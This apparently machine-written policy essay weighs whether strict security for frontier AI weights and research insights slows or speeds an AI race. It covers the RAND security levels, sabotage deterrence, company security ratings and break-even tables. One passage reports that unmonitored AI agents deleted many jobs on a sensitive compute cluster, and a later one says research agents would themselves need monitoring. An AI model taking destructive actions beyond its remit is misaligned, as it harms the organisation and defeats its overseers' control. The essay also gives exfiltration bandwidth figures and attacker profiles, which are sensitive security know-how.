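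Theft is also a poor way to calm a rival. The rival learns what the leader had on the day of the theft, but the leader may already be training something better. Any reassurance is one-sided, because a leader that discovers the theft has a new reason to hurry.

Even a rival that steals the model will relax only if it had overestimated the leader. Levin thinks companies instead underestimate how close their competitors are to *superintelligence* (AI far beyond human ability), because they underestimate how close they are themselves. A rival that saw the leader's real model might then race harder. Habryka agreed that countries probably underestimate AI now, but would not be surprised by a later overreaction like the one he saw during the COVID pandemic.

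### Levin's example, with the sum redone

Levin answered with an example of two racers, X and Y, which could be companies or countries. X has a system that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, X could use it to train a much better system in four months, then use that system to train a superintelligence in another four. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so each step would take it 20 months even with X's weights. Without the weights, Y would need about 18 months to build a system as good as X's current one, with an 80% range of 12 to 24 months.

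Neither side knows exactly how long each step will take. X thinks each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months, while Y, which knows less about them, thinks they could take 1 to 16. Levin multiplies these ranges by five for Y's steps because Y has a fifth of the compute. Y therefore expects each of its own steps to take 10 to 40 months, and X expects them to take 5 to 80.

He concludes that, after a theft, X must allow for Y reaching superintelligence in as little as 5 months. If Y has to build the first system itself, X can count on 12 + 5 = 17 months. In that time, X could put more than half of its compute into safety, negotiate with Y, and perhaps work out ways to verify an agreement and share the benefits.

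But the range of 5 to 80 months covers only one step, and Y has two left. Levin treats it as covering both, and compares it with the 8 months that X needs for both of its steps. If Y's two steps take equally long, X's range for Y doubles to 10 to 160 months. If the lengths of the two steps are independent, the low end rises further, to about 18 months when X's uncertainty is log-normal (the usual choice for a range with the same ratio on each side of the middle).

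The table uses the more cautious 10 months. Its last column assumes that the pace of research rises only with the square root of compute (a = 0.5 in the catch-up model), so Y's disadvantage shrinks from a factor of five to about 2.2. The lower rows give the share of compute that X could divert from the race and still finish before the deadline, if X's two steps take eight months at full speed.

| | Levin's sum | Both steps counted | Both steps, pace rising with the square root of compute |
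|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline if Y has X's weights | 5 months | 10 months | 4.5 months |
| Deadline if Y has to match them first | 17 months | 22 months | 16.5 months |
| Compute X can spare after a theft | none | 20% | none |
| Compute X can spare without a theft | 53% | 64% | 76% |

The example still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. After a theft, X can set aside at most a fifth of its compute for safety and still finish first. Without a theft, it can set aside almost two-thirds. The two deadlines are 12 months apart in every column because X expects Y to need at least 12 months to match its system unaided. If a rival could match it in six months, as today's lag between public models would suggest, security would gain X only six months. X's deadline would then be 16 months instead of 10, and it could set aside half of its compute for safety.

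X's fear in this example comes entirely from its uncertainty. On the central estimates, Y would need 40 months after the theft and X would need 8, so X could take its time. If the only uncertainty were how hard the two steps are, Y could never win against X at full speed, because an easy step would be easy for X too and Y would still take five times as long. Y can win only if X has misjudged Y's compute or methods, or if X slows down too much. Habryka could cite this example in support of his view, because X would have far less reason to rush if it could see what Y was doing.

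### Who would spend the extra time on safety

Extra months help only if the leader uses them well. Levin is much more worried about an X that tries to grab enormous power in secret than about one everybody is watching. He hopes that if the world learned about such a system almost immediately, public pressure would push X towards commitments on safety and sharing. A longer lead without that pressure could leave everyone worse off.

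His example also has only two racers, but the American companies compete with one another as well as with China. A lead of 22 months over Chinese developers would do little for OpenAI's safety work if Anthropic were two months behind, because OpenAI would still have to hurry to stay ahead. This is a weak point in Dario Amodei's claim that US companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. No single company can use the country's lead to slow down unless the others slow down too. Security against China gives the American government time that it could use, for instance, to get the companies to agree on a common pause.

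### Security that arrives just after the theft

Another participant in the thread focused on when extreme security will arrive rather than whether a developer has it. In this participant's scenario, a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, mainly for commercial reasons, and the risk of theft hardly discourages it. China steals the model immediately. Shortly afterwards the US government secures the company, so China cannot steal the next model, but Chinese research is now much faster too. To stay ahead, the United States races to build AIs much smarter than humans. If the company had been secured a little earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and could probably have waited longer before building such systems.

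This sequence also undermines the moat argument. A company that expects the government to secure it within a year or two can anticipate a lasting lead whatever happens to its current model, so leaving the current weights exposed would do little to make it less eager to build the next one.

If research runs at ten times the normal speed, each month of delay exposes methods and models that would normally take ten months of research to produce. A thief with much less compute would normally fall behind again over the next generation of models, but in this scenario that generation might decide the race.

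The participant also considered whether it might be better not to prepare extreme security in advance. A company that suddenly needed it might have to stop work to install it, which would slow the race for a while. The participant was a bit sceptical that anyone would stop, especially if AI were advancing fast, and thought the pause might come at the wrong time. Ideally, developers would pause only once they had AI powerful enough to transform the world.

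Setting a date for better security could create a risk, since a rival that learned of it would know to steal the weights before then. In *AI 2027*, Beijing holds back from stealing Agent-1 because it may get only one chance. If Chinese leaders had expected OpenBrain to shut them out within weeks, they would have had good reason to steal Agent-1 instead of waiting.

Habryka's more basic objection was about feasibility. He expects states to be able to steal almost anything built with modern computer systems, and thinks protecting a model's weights from them would be an unprecedented achievement. If he is right, extreme security will not arrive in time for anyone to benefit from it.

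### Counting warheads and copying models

Asked why seeing a rival's model would reduce racing, Habryka compared it to knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has. Two states that can count each other's warheads do not have to build extra ones in case the other has hidden some.

The Cold War partly supports Habryka's view. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had convinced US intelligence that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Uncertainty had helped drive the race, as he would expect. But the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so better information did not end the build-up.

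Levin found three differences between warheads and models. Inspectors can count warheads without acquiring any, but stealing a model means acquiring it. Owning more warheads barely helps a state make more, whereas an AI that automates research helps build the next AI. Finally, counting reassures people only if their estimates were uncertain but right on average, and Levin doubts that they were.

Levin later added a fourth. Once a state has several thousand warheads, more of them bring almost no advantage, however many its opponent has. With powerful AI models, each side may feel unable to stop improving its own, because an opponent that continues might gain a huge advantage. Levin thought this was probably true of AI, but noted that the belief would drive a race even if it were false.

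Habryka agreed that a model's ability to help build its successor is an important argument against letting it spread, and he found it very scary that more of the world's resources might go into AI research with the best model. He still thought the comparison with warheads useful because he expects compute to matter more than weights or algorithms, which is his best argument. A state cannot copy a chip by looking at it, a large data centre is hard to hide, and the number of chips limits what a state can do with any model it has, so chips resemble warheads far more than weights do. Inspectors could count them and reassure both sides without giving either side anything it could use. The comparison is therefore a much better argument for an agreement to count chips than for letting rivals steal models.

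### Looking without taking

A participant in the LessWrong thread suggested another way to reassure rivals, which was to give every country limited access to the leader's model through an interface like the one paying customers use, while keeping the weights secure. Habryka thought this would bring many of the same benefits if a rival could be sure that the interface led to the leader's most powerful model and that nobody had deliberately weakened it. He doubted that anyone could prove both without leaking information. Another reply pointed to OpenMined, which develops tools for outside access to private AI systems, as one group working on the problem.

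Tests of a model can prove only that the leader has at least the ability the model shows, but the rival fears that the leader has more. Test results would therefore have to come with evidence about everything the leader could be hiding, especially how much compute went into training and what the rest of its chips were doing. Access to the model and inspection of data centres would work better together than alone.

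Access could also help the rival copy the model, since distillation requires only the model's answers. But testing a model takes far fewer answers than distilling it. UK AISI's short cyber tasks took 350 attempts per model, whereas Anthropic accused MiniMax of more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A strict limit on the number of questions would let rivals measure a model without learning much from it. The limit would be less useful against a state that wanted only a few answers, such as a way into a particular network. In that case, a neutral tester could run the questions and report only the scores.

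Partial transparency may be worse than none. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, describes in the newsletter *Import AI 468* a game-theory paper about two firms that race towards a disaster and could stop. In the model, trust is the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational. The firms always race to disaster when trust is low, but when it is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds that each is rational, so tenfold better odds make an endless race about a hundred times less likely.

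With a middling amount of trust, the firms can either stop at once or race to disaster, and both outcomes are stable. Clark quotes the paper's finding that better detection can at first make matters worse. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and when both wait, neither stops. Each firm has reason to stop and stay stopped only when detection becomes fast enough. A few stolen models or occasional inspections may therefore leave two rivals who partly trust each other worse off than if they had no information, although a real race has more than two firms and more complicated motives.

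Openness also makes a developer more of a target. Levin conceded that a company with terrible security would have good reasons to delay announcing a system that could do 99% of the work of training new models. Another participant wanted government inspectors permanently stationed at AI companies but the companies' progress kept secret, since publicity might increase international tension and attract thieves or terrorists. This arrangement would protect the public from reckless companies, but it would not reassure a foreign government.

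### Sabotage as a substitute for theft

A rival that can neither steal the leader's model nor inspect it might try to destroy the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that this threat could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. The three authors think the major powers are already in this position, and recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

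Deterrence of this kind would weaken the moat argument. Strong security makes a lead more valuable only if the leader can benefit from that lead, and a leader that expected to be attacked once it pulled far ahead would have less reason to race. Its weights could still be worth protecting from terrorists, who cannot be deterred in the same way, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends protecting them.

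The plan depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing, and the leader might make its most important advance by improving its algorithms using chips it already owned. By Levin's numbers, Y could not rule out that X was two months from superintelligence, so Y might have only weeks to find out, decide and act.

False alarms are also a danger. Suppose one project in fifty is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency recognises 90% of real bids but also raises the alarm over 5% of ordinary projects. Among 1,000 projects, it would identify 18 of the 20 real bids and misjudge 49 of the 980 ordinary ones, so almost three in four alarms would be false. Acting on every alarm would mean repeated attacks between nuclear powers, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

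Strong security makes it harder for a rival to learn how good a model is, because the spies who might steal the model are also the people most likely to find out. Measures that keep thieves out can also block covert sabotage, as DeepCent's isolated data centre does in *AI 2027*. A state whose sabotage failed would have to either accept its rival's lead or bomb the rival's data centres. Bombing would destroy only the chips, since the leader could keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

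### When each side is right

Levin's case for strong security is convincing when the model greatly speeds up research, the rival would need a year or more to match it, and someone can make the leader spend its extra time on safety. The case is stronger still if research depends only weakly on compute, because a thief with few chips could then catch up. He accepts that the case would change if AI were unlikely to escape human control and the main danger were people using it to seize power or invade other countries. It might then be better for several projects to have advanced AI, provided that a small lead did not give an attacker a great advantage.

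Habryka's doubts are strongest when the rivals are nearly level, each fears the other more than it should, and compute largely determines who gets ahead. A stolen model would then do little for the thief's research but might calm the thief. The major powers are closer to this situation today. Chinese models are about half a year behind, the United States has several times as much compute, and AI still speeds up research only modestly, so a theft would probably change the pace of the race little in either direction. This would no longer hold if AI began to multiply the speed of research, and counting chips could calm a rival more safely than letting it steal a model.

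If the leader meant to use its lead to dominate others, however, strong security would give it more time to do so. Its rivals, unable to inspect or steal the model, would also have more reason to attack while they still could.

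## What to protect, how strongly and when

No developer can protect everything against everyone, so each has to decide which attackers to stop. Most discussion of this uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The scale has five security levels, each describing a company that could probably stop one class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same attacker classes to algorithmic insights.

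| Level | Attackers the company should stop | People | Time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, the company's own staff | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers and intelligence agencies in their routine work | 100 | A year | $10 million |
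| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The most capable states can run more than a hundred level-4 operations a year, and a company at level 4 stops most of them but not all. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, uses a stricter version of the scale, in which a company reaches a level only if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months. Even against a company that met this standard, a state that made six independent attempts a year would have about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once. RAND describes level 5 more cautiously than level 4, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the attackers in the last row.

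Nevo's team (RAND, 2024) identified 38 types of attack, from social engineering to armed takeover, and estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each. For example, they estimated that an amateur exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software would have less than a 20% chance of success, and the most capable states more than 80%.

### What the upper levels demand

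At level 2, a company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. Dean thinks the main difficulty at level 3 is restricting the fast internet connections that leave the data centres. A thief could steal a two-terabyte model in two months at about 390 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary home connection can manage. If the company capped outgoing traffic at 50 kilobytes a second, the theft would take about 15 months, and the model would be out of date by then. Such a cap is harder to impose on computers that serve customers, because they have to send out answers all day.

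RAND's 2024 list of urgent measures also includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them, hiring outside teams to attempt break-ins, and *confidential computing*, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area so even the machine's administrator cannot read them. RAND found none of these measures in wide use, but thought companies could adopt all of them within a year. Some of the measures it recommends for defending against the most capable states were not yet feasible.

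Protecting insights at level 3 already changes how people work. The company labels documents by sensitivity, divides its research into compartments and keeps a list of who has access to each one. It bans personal devices and removable drives from AI research and uses software to monitor employees for unusual behaviour.

At level 4, researchers do sensitive work on networks cut off from the internet, in rooms shielded against radio signals and eavesdropping. Encryption keeps compartments of work separate, so a planted employee gets the contents of only one. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and take holidays so that colleagues can notice anything odd while they are away. They can use AI coding assistants only if the assistants run on the company's own machines.

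Level 5 rules out remote work on protected insights. Staff need something like a government security clearance, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include on-site living quarters. Each compartment buys its equipment through a separate supply chain, in case a state has tampered with one of the chains.

### Why insights are harder to guard

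Dean compares a thief who must copy two terabytes to steal a model's weights with one who needs about a kilobyte a month, or fewer than 200 words, to keep up with the most important insights. The first thief needs about two billion times as much data as the second needs each month, although Dean gives the ratio as around a million. A traffic cap that would delay the theft of the weights by more than a year would delay the theft of a month's insights by a fiftieth of a second.

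Thieves can also get insights from people. Dean estimated in April 2025 that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He expected about 2,000 through 2026. He assumed that 0.5% of such employees secretly worked for the other side, roughly the share of spies among the most important people in the American atomic bomb project. That would mean five informants among 1,000 employees. He assumed the share would peak at 1% in 2026, which would mean 20 informants among 2,000.

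In his forecast, the company cuts the group to 200 in 2027 and then to about 100, and the last spy loses access along the way. That looks lucky, because if each person had a 1% chance of being a spy, a group of 100 would still have a 63% chance of containing at least one. A company therefore also has to limit how much any one person knows, which is why RAND centres its plan for insights on compartments.

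AI tools can undermine the compartments. An internal coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal a compartment's work to a researcher without access to it.

Most of the 20 experts RAND relied on were in security, and only one was an AI researcher, so their judgement is better evidence of how spies get information than of how much the restrictions would burden a laboratory.

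### Where the companies stand

The security assessments that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The ratings concern model weights, and the companies' insights are probably less secure. Dean's forecast has held up fairly well, since he expected the leading American companies to stay at level 2 until 2026 and then to have good reason to move to level 3.

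OpenAI replied that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Neither company gave a different rating in its reply, as reported in the press.

Anthropic's own risk report is firmer evidence than two anonymous sources. Anthropic published it on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, explains that Anthropic designed its protections for model weights against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states with newly discovered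 software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the latter two. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so a company that excludes the sophisticated ones arguably falls just short of it, which fits the assessments. ASL-3, Anthropic's label for its protections, belongs to a different scale.

Anthropic lists ten controls, including a cap on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that machines run only approved programs. It blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the controls provide.

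The same report describes the kind of lapses that level 3 should prevent. One appears to be the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April, when contractors got in through a flaw in a data-labelling vendor's platform and had access to the model for about two weeks. Anthropic says nobody reached any weights. In another case, unmonitored AI agents deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only because of the damage. Monitoring still did not cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters, which is a serious gap in defences against insiders at a company where agents do much of the work.

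Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and AI improves attackers' skills faster than companies improve their defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes distillation harder and checks customers more strictly.

At the end of September, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other adversaries to gain illegal access to model weights, and for details of the companies' defences (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation). The companies did not immediately reply to Reuters.

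Khanna warned that stealing an advanced model could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. The earlier estimates support this only for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research. His questions are useful whether or not he is right, because nobody outside the companies knows how often states try to steal model weights.

### The price of strong security

Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. RAND's experts agreed that the higher security levels would be expensive and were necessary against capable states, but they disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof and shielded rooms, which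 most experts from the intelligence world considered essential.

AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so the rule against belonging to two top compartments would hurt them more than it would people who build aircraft parts to a fixed design. Protecting weights disrupts daily work much less, because the company can lock up a file and still let its staff talk about how they made it.

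The difference in cost affects what is worth buying. RAND gives no figure for the slowdown, so suppose that good protection for weights slows research by 2% and that guarding insights as well, at level 4, slows it by 20%. As far as the race is concerned, protection is worth its cost if

monthly chance of theft × thief's gain > slowdown × leader's research speed,

where the leader's research speed is relative to ordinary research and the thief's gain is in months of ordinary research. The table takes the gains from the earlier estimates for stolen models and gives the monthly chance of theft at which protection breaks even.

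| Stolen model | Thief's gain | Break-even at a 2% slowdown | Break-even at a 20% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, doubles research speed | 4 months | 1% | 10% |
| Unreleased, fivefold speed-up, thief has the leader's compute | 24 months | 0.4% | 4% |
| Unreleased, fivefold speed-up, thief has a fifth of the leader's compute | about 7 months | 1.3% | 13% |

Dean polled security professionals, who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. If that means a 90% chance, the risk is about 4% a month from the date of his forecast. At that rate, the light protection is worthwhile in every row, while the heavy restrictions roughly break even in the middle row and are not worthwhile in the others. The table understates the value of the heavy restrictions because it counts only the stolen model, and they also protect insights. It also leaves out any harm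 a thief could do with the model. But the 4% covers the whole industry, so the risk to any one company is lower.

A company that accepts a 20% slowdown alone also falls behind competitors that do not. Each company might accept the restrictions if the others had to, but none wants to go first. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A common rule would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against Chinese developers.

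Companies probably cannot reach the highest levels of security without the government's help. Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and security expertise. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states first in importance, ahead of any technical measure. It also calls for public funding of protections that no company could justify commercially. Several of the paper's contributors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies. They disclose that they could profit from some of the recommendations, but do not list the deterrence strategy among them. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also recommended sharing information about threats and strengthening defences.

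A government agency that helps a company by vetting its researchers and approving its buildings would gain considerable influence over who works there and what they work on. Closed facilities also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI companies' internal systems. Giving a few vetted evaluators access would add little to the risk from 2,000 employees, but the companies would have to plan for them when designing the compartments.

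### Which asset to protect first

The right order for protecting these assets depends on what decides the race, so the table gives a recommendation for each asset under three assumptions. Companies would have to protect the first three assets. Protecting the American lead in chips is mostly the government's job, through export controls and action against smuggling.

| Asset | If compute decides | If insights decide | If AI soon automates AI research |
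|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Level 3, mainly to keep out criminals | Level 3 at least, since weights reveal some methods | Level 3; rivals can already use the model as customers |
| Unreleased weights | Level 3, or level 4 if the model has dangerous skills | At least the level chosen for insights | First priority: level 4 now, and level 5 before the model does most of the research |
| Insights | Level 2; a thief with few chips gains less from them | First priority: level 4 for the few methods rivals lack | Level 3 now, then stricter as fewer people need access |
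| Chips | First priority: enforce export controls and limit rentals abroad | Useful, because rivals need chips to test ideas | Nearly as urgent as unreleased weights, because chips limit how many copies a thief can run |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. That choice suits the first column when a model has dangerous skills. It is harder to defend in the second column, where Aschenbrenner's view that insights are worth more than a much bigger cluster would belong.

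The reverse choice, strong security for insights and weak security for weights, makes little sense under any assumption. RAND's levels for insights include the measures for weights at the same level, plus others, partly because a thief can learn some methods from the weights. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner therefore has to pay to protect both. Someone who thinks compute decides the race can avoid most of the cost of protecting insights, and should care more about whether customs officers find smuggled chips.

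Unreleased weights need at least level 3 in every column, and Anthropic already has some that would be valuable to a rival. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that a model called Model 2 is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web adds that Anthropic does not plan to release it. A state that stole the weights would have a model it could not get as a customer, and Anthropic says it cannot yet stop states from stealing weights.

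The second column also has a practical weakness. By the earlier estimate, a new method probably stays exclusive for four to 14 months, so rivals would probably have it before a company could finish building a shielded facility to protect it. The facility is worth having only if the company expects to keep producing important secrets for years, or if AI speeds up research so much that four months of secrecy become decisive, which is a case for the third column.

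### When to start

RAND advises companies that may need to protect insights at level 3 or higher within several years to begin preparing now. Secure buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers take the longest to put in place. Level 5 requires specialised construction and official approval, which can take years.

Dean expects a company to get from level 3 to level 5 for weights in about 12 months, with the government treating the work as a top priority and AI helping. He expects insights to take until 2028. Twelve months looks optimistic compared with RAND's estimate for the buildings. The professionals Dean polled thought it would take more than six months even with top-priority help, which doesn't rule out several years. Companies have also moved more slowly than they could have, since the two companies were still at or just below level 3 two and a half years after RAND said its urgent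 measures were feasible within a year.

Anthropic describes its original policy, from September 2023, as calling for stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model crossed a certain threshold of ability. This rule avoids paying for security before it is needed, but it works only if the company can put the safeguards in place before the dangerous model is finished. If level 4 takes two years to reach and a new generation of models arrives every six months, a company that waits for the threshold will finish four more generations before it is ready. In *AI 2027*, very strong security arrives less than a year after Agent-2 is finished, but China steals Agent-2 in the second month.

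Starting early also has drawbacks. If level-4 rules slow research by 20%, a company that adopts them two years before it needs them would lose nearly five months of progress, most of the lead that American developers now have over Chinese ones. Some of its best researchers would probably leave for competitors with open offices and fewer questions about their relationships, and they would take insights with them.

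Most of that slowdown comes from working under the rules rather than preparing for them. A company can put up the building, screen new employees and audit its suppliers while its researchers work much as before, then bring in the closed rooms and travel rules later. If the rules are never needed, it has wasted money but little research time. The government can also do some of the slow work in advance, such as setting up a clearance process for AI researchers.

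The restrictions might also become less burdensome by the time they are needed. Dean expects that once AI does most of the research, a company will need only 100 to 200 people who know its secrets, instead of 2,000. A group of that size would fit in one secure building, and few of its members would have to discuss their work with anyone outside. The AI agents doing the research would then hold most of the secrets, so the company would have to monitor them as closely as it monitors its staff.
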